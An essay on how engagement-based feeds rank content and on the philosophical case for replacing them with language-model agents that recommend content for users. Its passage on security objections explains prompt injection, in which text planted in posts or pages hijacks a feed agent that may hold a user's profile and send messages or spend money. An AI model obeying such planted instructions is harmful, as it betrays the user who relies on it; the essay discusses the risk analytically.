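# The ethics of language-model agents in recommendation and on engagement-driven platforms

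## How feeds are ranked and what a language-model agent would change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular person. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, and all of these rely mainly on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits. Ordering items mainly by the engagement they will probably produce is called engagement-based ranking. Critics blame this method for much of what people dislike about social media, and some philosophers and computer scientists propose replacing it with language-model agents, software that could take a person's wishes in ordinary words and find items that fit them. Companies can also train the same software to hold attention, sell or persuade. The ethical debate, much of which depends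 on how feeds are ranked, is about which of these uses people should want and who should control them.

### From billions of items to one screen

Platforms keep many details private, but the general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and finds the same stages on nearly every platform. A moderation filter first removes items that break the platform's rules. The system then retrieves perhaps 500 items the person might want, scores each one, sorts them by score, and adjusts the order for variety and other rules.

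Fetching has to use little computation, because no company can run its best model over billions of items each time somebody opens an app. On a feed built around followed accounts, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. Other feeds need a shortcut, such as the one described in Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023). One neural network turns Meta's data about the user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each item. Engineers train the pair so that the two lists are close together when the user is likely to engage with the item. Meta can compute the item lists in advance, so fetching only requires looking up the items nearest to the user. A light model then thins out thousands of candidates, and a heavy model scores the best 100. Facebook's short videos go through a similar process, in which a light model picks roughly 10 to 100 reels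 before the main predictions begin, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026. Past engagement therefore strongly influences which items reach the main scoring stage.

The score is a weighted sum:

*score* = sum of (*weight* × *predicted probability of each action*)

Some companies call this formula a value model. Instagram's version adds up the weighted probabilities that the user will click and like, and subtracts a weighted probability that the user will ask to see less. The ranking code that X published has the same form, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. A formula can also include terms unrelated to the user's behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether feeds help or hinder people in being themselves, reprints an illustrative formula in which a like counts 1,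 a comment 3 and a share 10, while probable clickbait counts minus 10.

The probabilities come from machine-learning models that engineers train on records of users' past behavior. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sums up the models' task as estimating how people similar to this user have responded to posts similar to this one. Similar users may follow the same accounts or share a language and a region, but the most important sign of similarity is that they have engaged with the same things. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves a record of over half a million videos. The predictions are still rough. Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends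 to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The models are better at predicting what will appeal in the aggregate, whether to large numbers of people or to some small group.

The company's staff may set the weights by hand or let an optimizer search for those that most improve one overriding measure, such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, then cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Some systems use a neural network instead of a fixed formula to produce the score. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the platform still chooses weights in these systems, because it assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and trains the network on those values.

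Sorting by score alone can produce a poor feed, because each item is scored independently of the others. If one political story makes people angry enough to reply, ten versions of it may fill the top ten places. Re-ranking breaks up such runs. Instagram's rules can keep posts by one author from appearing one after another, and can push down or remove items that look harmful. Variety often helps engagement too, because people may tire of a monotonous feed within a month even if it holds their attention at first.

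### Three posts and a choice of weight

Suppose three candidate posts remain and the formula counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. The numbers here are invented, and the probabilities are higher than real ones usually are. Post A is a friend's news, and the user will like it with probability 0.10 and reply with probability 0.01. Post B is an angry quarrel, with a probability of 0.05 for a like and 0.04 for a reply. Post C explains something the user has wondered about, with a probability of 0.08 for a like and 0.005 for a reply.

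Post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. The same formula gives 0.45 for B and 0.13 for C, so the feed runs B, A, C. Post B, the quarrel, ranks first because of predicted replies, even though it is the post the user is least likely to like. With these probabilities, any reply weight above about 1.7 would put it first.

In this example, the user also rates how worthwhile each post is, from 0 to 1, giving 0.8 to the friend's news, 0.2 to the quarrel, and 0.9 to the explainer. Dividing each engagement score by the highest one, 0.45, makes those scores run up to 1 like the ratings, and a weighted average then combines the two.

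| Post | Engagement score | Divided by the highest | User's rating | Half weight on ratings | 70% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, friend's news | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| B, angry quarrel | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| C, explainer | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

When the ratings carry half the weight, the order is A, B, C, and at 70% it becomes C, A, B. The change is abrupt. The quarrel leads until the ratings carry about 48% of the weight, and is already last at 51%. This kind of weighting is standard engineering. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026), for example, uses it to re-rank shopping recommendations, with one adjustable number that sets how much a product's carbon footprint counts relative to its predicted engagement.

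Data on likes and replies can't show which setting is right, because the settings differ in how much they favour the company's income from replies, the friend's wish for an audience, and the user's own opinion of an evening's reading. Choosing among them is a moral decision, even if nobody at the company sees it that way. Narayanan argues that when engineers try to stay neutral by relying on the data, they end up rewarding whoever is best at provoking engagement. He describes this outlook at Facebook and takes it seriously, since people of every political colour accuse platforms of bias. Letting an optimizer set the weights doesn't avoid the moral decision either, because somebody chose to have it maximize retention.

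The weights also affect what people post. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) models a platform on which each prediction reflects an item's true value to the user, the user's bias towards that kind of action, random noise, and the effort that the item's producer puts into provoking the action. If a reply counts as much as ten likes, producers have a reason to write posts that provoke replies. The three posts in the example are fixed, but a real platform that raised its reply weight would soon have more quarrelsome posts to rank.

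Meta uses viewers' survey answers to help rank Facebook Reels. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Few people answer, so engineers trained a small model to predict everyone else's answers, and its predictions are now part of the final scoring formula. When the older rules of thumb marked a video as a true interest, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

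So ratings and engagement don't necessarily diverge as sharply as they do in the invented example. But Meta gave well-matched videos only what it calls a modest boost, and it counted retention as a measure of success, so its results don't show what it would do if the two conflicted. The survey also asked only how well a video matched the user's interests, and a quarrel about football may match a fan's interests perfectly without being worth the fan's time.

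### What people do, say and would choose

Likes and ratings are evidence about different kinds of preference. A person's revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want, their stated preferences are what they say they want when asked, and their considered preferences are what they would choose with good information, real alternatives and self-control.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who stands beside a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them. The host, going by revealed preference, refills the bowl. If the host had asked, the guest might have stated a preference by saying "no more, thanks", or might have praised the chips out of politeness. The guest's considered preference is what they would choose knowing that dinner is twenty minutes away, with a salad within reach and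 the willpower to stop. A host who only wants the guest to be happy can still misjudge that preference by relying on how much the guest eats.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed in which each item either appeals to the user's impulsive side or doesn't. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without thinking about leaving. Otherwise, the user's reflective side decides whether another item is worth the time. If users had no impulsive side, they would stay only while they were getting something from the feed, and longer sessions would mean happier users. With an impulsive side, a long session can mean either that the content stayed worthwhile for longer or that more of it triggered the impulse to continue. A platform can't tell which from session length alone. The model assumes a company that cares only about users' welfare, so better motives among its leaders would not solve this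 problem.

Platforms infer what people want from what they do. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists a prediction of how likely someone is to "enjoy" a post, based on signals that include likes, comments, reshares and time spent. Brown objects that such signals miss second-order desires, which are wants about one's own wants. If someone clicks on gossip every night but wishes they didn't want to, the system records only the clicks.

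Asking users what they want to see helps, but only up to a point. Instagram users can already say what they would like more or less of through a feature that Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* calls "Tune Your Algorithm". Yet *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question can sway them. Their answers also leave things out. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of 698 users of a news recommender, the category that a person clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time, compared with 62% for shuffled lists of interests. The overlap between all the categories people named and the ones they mostly read was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap may come from weakness of will, and some from people not thinking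 to list everything they would be glad to read.

Considered preferences are even harder to determine, because no log or survey records them directly. A designer can only estimate them from behaviour, survey answers, or a longer conversation in which the person can explain their views and change their mind. Such conversations were not practical for recommenders before language models.

### Handing the work to a language model

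A language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) describes two further stages of training. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of helpful answers. They then have people compare pairs of its answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The resulting system can follow instructions and hold a conversation.

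A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as web search. To use a tool, the model writes a line of text in the right form, and a program then runs the search or opens the web page and returns the result for the model to read. For example, the model might search, read the results, search again in different words, and stop when it has enough information.

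Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who favour such agents on moral grounds, distinguish two designs in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*. In a language-model-assisted recommender, the pipeline stays the same and the model only labels or scores items. It might mark post B as hostile and pass a number to the formula, where it becomes one more weighted term. The company still fetches the candidates and sets the weights.

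A tool that re-ranks a platform's feed is limited to the posts the platform has selected. The method in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets people rank posts by the values they want to see, which they can set with sliders, but it reorders only what a platform's "For You" feed has already returned. Its formula omits engagement because the platform has already filtered the posts for it. A user who asks for patient explanations therefore gets the most patient posts among those the platform expected to be engaging.

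In a language-model-agent recommender the model itself decides where to look, what to fetch and how to order it. Lazar and colleagues list four modules that any language-model recommender needs, and they matter most here:

- a record of the user's preferences, and of relevant social values, that the user can read and correct;
- a record of what the feed has shown before, including how varied it has been;
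- a way of finding candidates, either inside a platform or by browsing the web;
- a reasoning step that puts the other three together and ranks the items.

Suppose the user of the three posts has an agent of this kind and has written in the preference record: "News from friends first, then things that teach me something. No fights, unless they're about my town." The history shows four explainers since breakfast. The agent checks the friends' accounts on several platforms, a few blogs and the local paper. It returns the friend's news, one explainer on a new subject, and the quarrel, because it is about closing the town library. A reply-weighted formula would also have shown the quarrel, but because of the replies it drew. If the user has seen enough about the library, adding one sentence to the record should be enough to change the next feed.

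The agent still has to make trade-offs. "Friends first" doesn't specify how dull a friend's post has to be before an excellent explainer may overtake it, and the model will decide this without a number that anyone can inspect. Lazar raised a similar worry about models whose developers train them on an unranked list of principles, because it is unclear how the model weighs the principles when they conflict. With a formula, an auditor could at least find a bad weight. A language model also needs far more computation per item than a conventional ranker, so Lazar and colleagues expect a light model to draw up a shortlist for a stronger one. That brings back a fetching stage, which again raises the questions of who runs it and what it leaves out.

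Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI are a separate case, because the conversation is the product and there need not be a feed behind it. Their training can still favor engagement. The second model in Lazar's account learns to predict which of two answers a person will judge better. If a company instead trains it to predict which answer will keep the person typing, or bring them back tomorrow, the same procedure produces a chatbot tuned to keep people talking. Unlike a ranking formula, which can only choose among posts that other people wrote, such a chatbot writes each reply for the one person reading it.

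## The moral argument for agents that choose content for the user

The fullest moral argument for language-model-agent recommenders comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar and three co-authors. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, set out what they think is wrong with present feeds and why agents could do better. They posted the paper in October 2024 and revised it in July 2025 under the title *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* also published it in 2025. In outline, the argument is this:

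1. Present recommender systems depend on mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few companies, read people almost entirely through their behaviour, and weaken attentional agency, which is a person's ability to direct their attention deliberately and for reasons.
2. Each of these things is bad in itself, whatever else it may cause.
3. Language-model agents could filter and rank content without depending on these faults to the same degree, and people could build them without the platforms' permission.
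4. Researchers and engineers who want to improve online communication should therefore develop such agents.

The conclusion is about where to put research effort, so it is easier to defend than the claim that everyone would be better off with an agent now. Someone could accept the conclusion and still expect many such agents to turn out badly. But the argument also assumes, without listing it as a premise, that agents won't bring new faults as bad as the old ones. Most of the objections are to this assumption.

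Lazar and colleagues claim less than many critics of social media do. They sort the harms of online communication into abuse, pollution of the information people rely on, and manipulation, but decline to say that recommenders caused any of them. They think the evidence is hard to interpret and that people may bring the same vices to any medium. They call trying to heal public debate online "likely a fool's errand". A field experiment in which changing the ranking had no effect on political hostility would therefore not refute their argument.

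This caution makes the argument depend heavily on the second premise. They cite existing literature on surveillance and don't argue the point themselves. A reader who thinks it harmless for a company to log viewing times, so long as nothing bad follows, will reject the argument at this point.

### Surveillance, and what an agent needs to know

To choose well, a recommender has to work out what each item is, what each person wants, and which items suit which people. Current systems do all three by recording users' behaviour and would do them far worse without those records.

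Engineers can make tracking more private. Differential privacy adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick one person out of the data, and federated learning trains a shared model on people's own devices, where the raw records stay. Lazar and colleagues reply that such methods protect individuals' privacy but do nothing about the harm that mass data collection does to groups and to society. A company may still know how to influence millions of people from data in which it can't identify anyone.

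Their remedy builds on Lazar's earlier idea of the attention guardian, a language-model agent that filters content in the user's interest. Lazar compares present recommenders to vampires, which need the blood of the living, and language models to combustion engines, which run on fossils. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of data, but afterwards it can identify what a post is about from its content and learn a person's preferences from their answers to its questions, without data on what everybody else is watching.

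This assumes that reading and conversation can replace live behavioural data, and a small experiment provides some evidence on that question. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 people download their own records from services including Google, Amazon and X and give them to an agent. In one test, the agent picked YouTube videos and the participants marked the ones they would want to watch, without knowing what data each pick was based on. They wanted 53.3% of the picks when the agent had only their YouTube history, and 61.6% when it also had their searches, purchases and posts. Most of the gain came from suggestions outside their usual viewing, where the share they wanted rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. The extra data helped less in a second test, in which the agent had to identify people's later Amazon purchases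 among 40 decoys. It placed at least one real purchase in its top five 90% of the time, up from 86.6%.

The study had only fifteen participants, and none of its agents had to work from stated wishes alone, so the results don't show how well an agent would do without behavioural data. They do suggest that more behavioural data helps, which gives users a reason to share it and companies a reason to ask for it. The records existed only because Google, Amazon and X had kept them. An agent could instead keep its own log on the user's machine. That would be a real moral gain, because the user would control the log and nobody would have a view of millions of lives, but the log would still record what the user does all day.

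An agent that relies on one user's records also lacks what platforms learn by comparing people, such as that buyers of one book tend to like another. A language model learns some of these patterns from text, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model combined with data on many users did better than either alone.

Where the model runs matters at least as much. If it runs on an AI company's servers, that company receives a fuller picture of the person than any single platform had, and Wang and colleagues concede that this could be worse than the present arrangement. Lazar hoped that people would one day run highly capable agents locally, fully under their own control. By 2026 the hardware had moved some way towards this. Wang and colleagues note that consumer devices now run models that needed the cloud a year earlier. But their experiment used Anthropic's Claude models, which run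 in the cloud, and participants first had to remove identifying details from their records. As a compromise, they suggest servers with sealed hardware that the operator can't look into. The privacy part of the argument is therefore sound for an agent that runs on the user's own device, but nobody has yet shown that such an agent can do this job as well as one that runs in the cloud.

### Who decides what billions of people see

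Only whoever distributes the content has access to behavioural data. A platform's recommender works better the more people and posts the platform gathers, so Lazar and colleagues argue that the technology favours large platforms. A few owners can then amplify some voices and make others disappear.

Lazar and colleagues see the disappointing record of middleware as evidence for this. Middleware is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user. Its advocates hoped for a market where people could choose a ranker as they choose a newspaper, but little has come of it apart from early efforts on the social network Bluesky. They think this is probably because an outside ranker usually needs the platform's behavioural data, which the platform has commercial and legal reasons not to share. If an agent can work without that data, anyone can supply one, and central control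 over attention weakens when everyone has their own agent.

An agent can choose posts for a user only if it can access them. Lazar expected the major platforms to stop agents from browsing their sites on users' behalf, and thought the first benefits would come on networks with open protocols, such as Mastodon, where no owner can block access. The law offered limited help when Lazar and colleagues revised their paper. The European Union's Digital Markets Act required large platforms to open only their messaging services to competitors, and in the United States the ACCESS Act, which would go further, was still a proposal.

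A second assumption is that power spreads out once it leaves the platforms. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) examines a market in which a user's agent asks several platforms for suggestions and merges them into one list. As more platforms join, the number of candidates grows much faster than the number of suggestions a person will read, so the agent becomes the direct influence on what the person notices. Power spreads if thousands of independent agents play this role, but if two or three companies supply nearly all of them, it ends up with those companies instead. Lazar also recognised this risk, writing that an agent standing between people and all their digital technology could give extraordinary power to whoever shapes its behaviour. He named Apple as a likely builder of attention guardians because it is independent of the big social platforms, but Apple is itself a very large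 company. Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt later warned in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that agents under the platforms' control could deepen surveillance and lock-in.

### Values that no click expresses

The third charge is that recommenders are behaviourist, meaning they infer what people want from what people do. Part of the charge concerns the gap between revealed and considered preferences, as when people complain about the moral outrage in their feeds but keep engaging with it.

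Lazar and colleagues also consider values that concern society as a whole. They say they value a public sphere that supports democratic debate, but have arguably never faced a single choice that would turn this value into a preference. Each click is about one post, so a system that learns only from clicks can't pick up such a value, however much data it has. If it gives each person what suits them one choice at a time, the combined result may be something few of them would have chosen.

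A user can state a value to a language model as an instruction, such as "I'd like to understand what people who vote differently from me are worried about, even when I'd rather watch football." Lazar and colleagues compare this to a new human assistant's first week, when a direct instruction immediately changes what the assistant does, whereas a feed would need months of scrolling to learn the same thing. Lazar would also allow the agent to be modestly paternalistic, as long as it is open about doing so.

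An agent that belongs to the user doesn't solve a collective action problem just by understanding it. If the feed is better for everyone when all agents include some opposing views, each user still has a reason to turn those views off and benefit from other people's willingness to see them. Someone could require every agent to include them, but then the agent would no longer answer only to its user. Lazar and colleagues want agents to serve both the person and society, but they don't say which should take priority when the two conflict.

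The remedy also assumes that people can say what they want. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, doubt this for matters of taste. They work at Spotify, which makes money by recommending music, so they have an interest in the question, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. They say that handing a decision to an agent works best when preferences are explicit, when something other than the person's feelings can show whether the choice was good, and when little is at stake. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, but choosing what to watch tonight meets only the last, because people often form a preference by looking at the options, and no agent can check in advance whether a film or novel will move someone.

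This objection has limited force against an agent that draws up a feed, because the person still makes the final choice. Abdollahpouri and colleagues accept that agents can usefully narrow the options even for entertainment. They put a morning news briefing in the middle of their scale, with the agent as curator and the human as judge. The objection does apply to an agent that relies on a preference record that is never updated, since it would keep serving the tastes its user could describe when the record was written. Philosophers also dispute whether satisfying preferences, even considered ones, is the right aim.

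### Attention directed for reasons

The charge about agency starts from how passive feeds let people be. The system tracks their behavior, learns from choices they barely notice making, and serves the next item. If they want something different, they can retrain it by scrolling differently for weeks or use blunt tools such as muting a word. They can't inspect the model or correct what it has inferred about them. Lazar and colleagues keep this charge modest too, noting that nobody has to use a given feed and that calling users puppets is an exaggeration. They think the exaggeration itself does harm, because people who believe an algorithm has captured their political opponents' minds stop believing that those opponents hold their views in good faith.

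With an agent, the user could ask why a post appeared, read the answer, and change the instruction behind it. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are not perfectly faithful, so the answer may not describe what actually produced the choice. This remedy can still work, because users can edit the instruction and see whether the feed changes, which tells them more than any explanation would.

It is unclear whether people want to direct their attention at all. Lazar and colleagues report that at most a few percent of users touch the controls that platforms already offer. They treat this as a fault in present feeds, but it could equally be evidence against their remedy. If people ignore the controls because the controls are clumsy, being able to use plain language may get more of them to state their preferences. But if they ignore the controls because they came to relax, they will also ignore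 an agent that asks about their second-order desires.

### Feeds with no ranking, and feeds with better signals

Some users, especially on Mastodon, want an alternative to agents that drops predictive ranking altogether and shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. This fully answers two of the four charges, since a reverse-chronological feed needs no behavioural data and no guesses about anyone's preferences. Lazar gives another argument for it in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Whoever ranks posts by merit judges what is good for other people and so stands above them. Ordering posts by time requires no such judgement, and in that respect an unranked feed treats people more equally.

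Lazar nevertheless rejects the unranked feed, for reasons he repeats in co-authored work. It makes users do all the filtering, by keeping lists, muting reposts and unfollowing people who write too much. It does little to help them find anything outside their network. It favours whoever posted last, which is inconvenient for users whose friends live in another time zone. And it isn't really neutral, because the platform still decides who can reply, what counts as abuse and how easily a post can spread.

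These complaints concern convenience and discovery more than justice, and experiments on chronological feeds can test some of them. They also conflict with the rest of the case. The authors object that an unranked feed demands too much attentional agency from its users, yet they recommend a system whose main appeal is that users take charge of their attention. These positions are consistent only if telling an agent what one wants takes much less work than sorting posts by hand. That may well be true, and it suggests combining the two reforms by giving users their own agents on top of an unranked network, which is what Lazar hopes for with Mastodon.

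The other reform keeps the current recommender systems but gives them better signals, such as survey answers or scores for how hostile a post is. Lazar and colleagues find this more promising. It can bring a ranking closer to what people would say they value, but the models still learn from behavioural records, the company still controls them, and the improvement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Lazar and colleagues prefer agents mainly because of this dependence on the company's wishes, since agents could bypass the gatekeepers.

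It is a good reason to start research on something else, but not to neglect better signals in the meantime. Meta already ranks short videos using predictions of users' survey answers, at a scale no independent agent approaches. Better signals can reduce one of the four faults for a very large number of people now, while agents might reduce all four for the people who adopt them.

### How well the replies to objections hold up

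In 2024 Lazar still thought language models were too weak at planning to act reliably without supervision in high-stakes settings. This objection has quickly weakened as agents have improved. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute credits the improvement mainly to reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering and made agents capable of valuable real work. Wang and colleagues note that millions of people now use such agents every day. Lazar and colleagues list nine other objections, and their replies vary considerably in strength.

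The first objection is cost, and the reply is that the price of running language models is falling and will approach that of older systems. Prices have moved in that direction so far, but the forecast has not yet come true for heavy use. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed the price of running a cloud model over years of searches and purchases among the obstacles to adoption. Local models would remove the charge for each query, but the user would have to own a machine that can run them.

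Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, built an agent that relies on the related items a site already shows on each page. The agent picks a promising item, looks at what the site recommends on that item's page, and repeats this up to eight times. It then chooses ten items from everything it has seen, so one list takes nine calls to the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Sato tested it on film, music and shopping data, with a standard recommender standing in for the site. The agent produced lists with five films from before 1990 and five later ones 68% of the time, while the site's own lists never had that balance. For an even split between cheap and expensive household goods, the agent succeeded 64% of the time and the site 16%. Even with only one extra page opened, the agent did much better than the site's lists. Sato warns that the extra requests could slow the user down or burden the service,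 and proposes reusing pages the user has already visited.

The second objection is that somebody has to index all the world's posts before an agent can search them, and that whoever does so will become the new centre of power. Lazar and colleagues reply that open networks, and small models that draw up shortlists, reduce the need for a single index, though this only sketches a design. Their better point is that even a single central index needn't do everything a platform does. It could list posts without hosting them, ranking them or tracking readers. Sato's agent likewise takes over the choosing, without the site's permission, and finds items that a tool limited to re-ranking the site's list could never reach. But everything it finds comes through the site's recommender, which learned from users' behaviour, so the site still controls both the index and the tracking.

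Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no easy solution" to the problem of effort. They say designers will have to strike a balance, and they present this as a hope.

They also cite evidence against the worry that language models can't hold a stable picture of someone's values over months. In one study, profiles written in plain language predicted preferences about as well as matrix factorization, a standard method that finds patterns in many users' past ratings. In another, a model learned short profiles from conversation. But matrix factorization is a tool of the behaviourist approach they reject, so matching its predictions doesn't show that a profile can represent what someone would want on reflection. They add that an accurate profile is dangerous if it leaks. Liu and Wang (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, favour profiles that people can read,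 correct and carry between services, and they list ownership, access and accountability among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

Platforms may resist by adopting just enough of the technology to keep their position. Lazar and colleagues reply that regulators have the motive and authority to step in, and that agents may become the normal way of using a computer, with recommendation as one of the things they do. But regulators have had that motive and authority for some time. Lazar and colleagues themselves say that universal agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives, so the spread of agents doesn't answer a worry about powerful companies.

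The security objection is the most serious of the nine. Language models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they are reading. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by placing text in a post or web page that the agent treats as an instruction. A feed agent is exposed to such attacks because it constantly reads text written by strangers. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect commercial pressure to have a similar effect. They expect sellers to inflate the descriptions that agents read, much as they once gamed search engines, and payment to be hidden in data that no human looks at.

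Lazar and colleagues answer that the threat is "not clearly worse than today's status quo" and that researchers are working on it. The comparison is doubtful, because a bad post in an ordinary feed can mislead its reader, but a hijacked agent holds a detailed profile of its user and may be able to send messages or spend money. Their point about limiting what agents can do is more convincing. An agent that can only read and sort has few ways to do damage outside the feed, and recommendation needs little more than that. It could still distort the feed, and the user might never notice.

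Advocates of these agents make two replies to the fear of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. They say that people can already shut themselves in and mostly don't, and that users can ask an agent for variety. Sato's results support the point about variety. An agent told to cover as many genres as possible produced film lists with 8.9 genres on average, compared with 5.5 in the site's lists. The other reply is weaker, because building a bubble by hand takes effort, and part of an agent's appeal is that it makes any kind of feed easy to have.

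Some critics object to any use of language models, because developers trained them on work they had no licence to use, and because the training harmed the environment and benefited large technology companies. One reply is that present recommenders depend on surveillance, whereas a developer could in principle train a language model on licensed data with clean power. On this view, the objections apply to how companies train models and don't settle whether people should use existing ones. The distinction is real, but the reply is incomplete, because using today's models helps fund the training of future ones, and running them also takes energy.

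### When everyone sends a servant to the square

The last objection is that agents would make social media less social. Lazar and colleagues themselves compare it to staying at home while a servant goes to the town square, listens to what people are saying and reports back. People form their tastes partly by seeing what others like, and if everyone sent an agent to collect posts, there could be few people left on the network. Lazar and colleagues call this a design challenge and see no reason to think it can't be solved.

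Lazar's earlier work gives reasons to take this argument more seriously. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar argues that freedom of expression can't guide platforms by itself, because they can't avoid choosing which of many permitted posts people see. Lazar instead proposes an ideal of communicative justice, under which arrangements for public communication should serve people's interests in communicating and share the benefits and burdens fairly among equals. Some of these interests belong to individuals, such as being heard, learning, finding a community and being entertained. The most important collective interest is what Lazar calls civic robustness, the capacity of people subject to some power to find one another, hold that power to account and prepare to act together.

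Civic robustness depends on shared attention. Suppose a factory pollutes a river, and a thousand personal agents each tell their user about it. All thousand users are now informed, but none of them knows that the others are. On a public feed, they would have seen from the replies and share counts that other people knew too. Lazar regards this common knowledge as essential to forming a public, and a personal agent does not create it.

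Speakers also have claims under this ideal. Lazar applies the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to the chance of reaching an audience. Talent and effort may make a difference, but race, sex and inherited advantage should not. An agent that serves only its user has no reason to promote such equality. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026) identifies this gap in existing agent-based recommenders, where creators' exposure is a by-product of ranking items by relevance. A platform could at least decide to give newcomers some exposure, but if every reader has a separate agent, nobody is in a position to make that decision.

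The essay also rejects two ideas that a defender of personal agents might use. Lazar thinks it unwise to rest everything on users' preferences, because platforms help to form them, and calls relying on consumer choice to solve collective action problems "a nonstarter". A market in personal agents is a form of consumer choice. Such a market does well on one of Lazar's tests, that whoever governs people's attention should have the authority to do so, because people can plainly authorize agents to manage their own attention. But these individual permissions don't add up to a collective decision about what a town should discuss.

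Agents could restore part of what is lost, for example by telling each user what many people nearby are reading. To do so, they would have to pool information about what everyone reads. People might agree to that on better terms than platforms offer now, but it would bring back some of the data collection that agents are supposed to make unnecessary.

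## What such an agent should aim at, and who should control it

Engineers describe recommender systems as giving users what they want, and this is also the obvious aim for an agent that chooses content. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this description lacks a coherent foundation. On this familiar account, a recommender estimates people's preferences and uses the estimates to pick good items for them. The account also serves as a moral justification, because it assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off.

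### From clicks to welfare

The justification works only if people's choices show what they prefer and getting what they prefer is good for them. Khosrowi and Beck find no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate in current research on recommenders. They say the field relies on old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy measures for recommenders also treat behaviour as the true record of satisfaction. A system that perfectly predicted people's clicks would score perfectly on those measures even if people regretted every click.

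Predictions can also make themselves true. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that systems which steer the world they predict create new responsibilities for developers and regulators. Suppose a new user would click on a tenth of the posts they see about either cycling or gardening, but the system starts by guessing that they prefer cycling. It shows 90 cycling posts and 10 gardening posts, and gets nine clicks on cycling and one on gardening. The guess looks right if an engineer only counts clicks, but comparing click rates shows that the user is equally interested in both. Better statistics can't fix the problem if seeing 90 cycling posts makes the user prefer cycling, because the system has then made its prediction true.

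This argument undermines the claim that higher engagement is evidence that users are better off. It doesn't show that recommendations are bad for people. Nearly everyone would rather have YouTube's suggestions than a random sample of its videos, and a service can be useful without being based on a theory of welfare.

### Asking people instead of watching them

An agent that interviews its user can learn about wishes that never show up in behaviour, which partly corrects for the gap between what people choose and what they prefer. But the interview introduces its own errors. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form a preference only when asked for it. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the odds are identical. Their preferences also vary with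 whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences influences them. An agent that begins with "Would you like to waste less time on gossip?" will record different preferences from one that asks "What do you like to read when you're tired?"

Such influence can be harmless or even welcome. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She doesn't realize that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. The question helped create the desire, but nobody would say that the colleague manipulated her.

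Satisfying people's preferences still may not make them better off, since people can sincerely want things that harm them. One response, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes, is to hold an AI system to standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system, instead of aiming at preferences. For example, a librarian who answers questions honestly and doesn't hide part of the catalogue is doing the job well, even if nobody can measure whether the books improved anyone's life.

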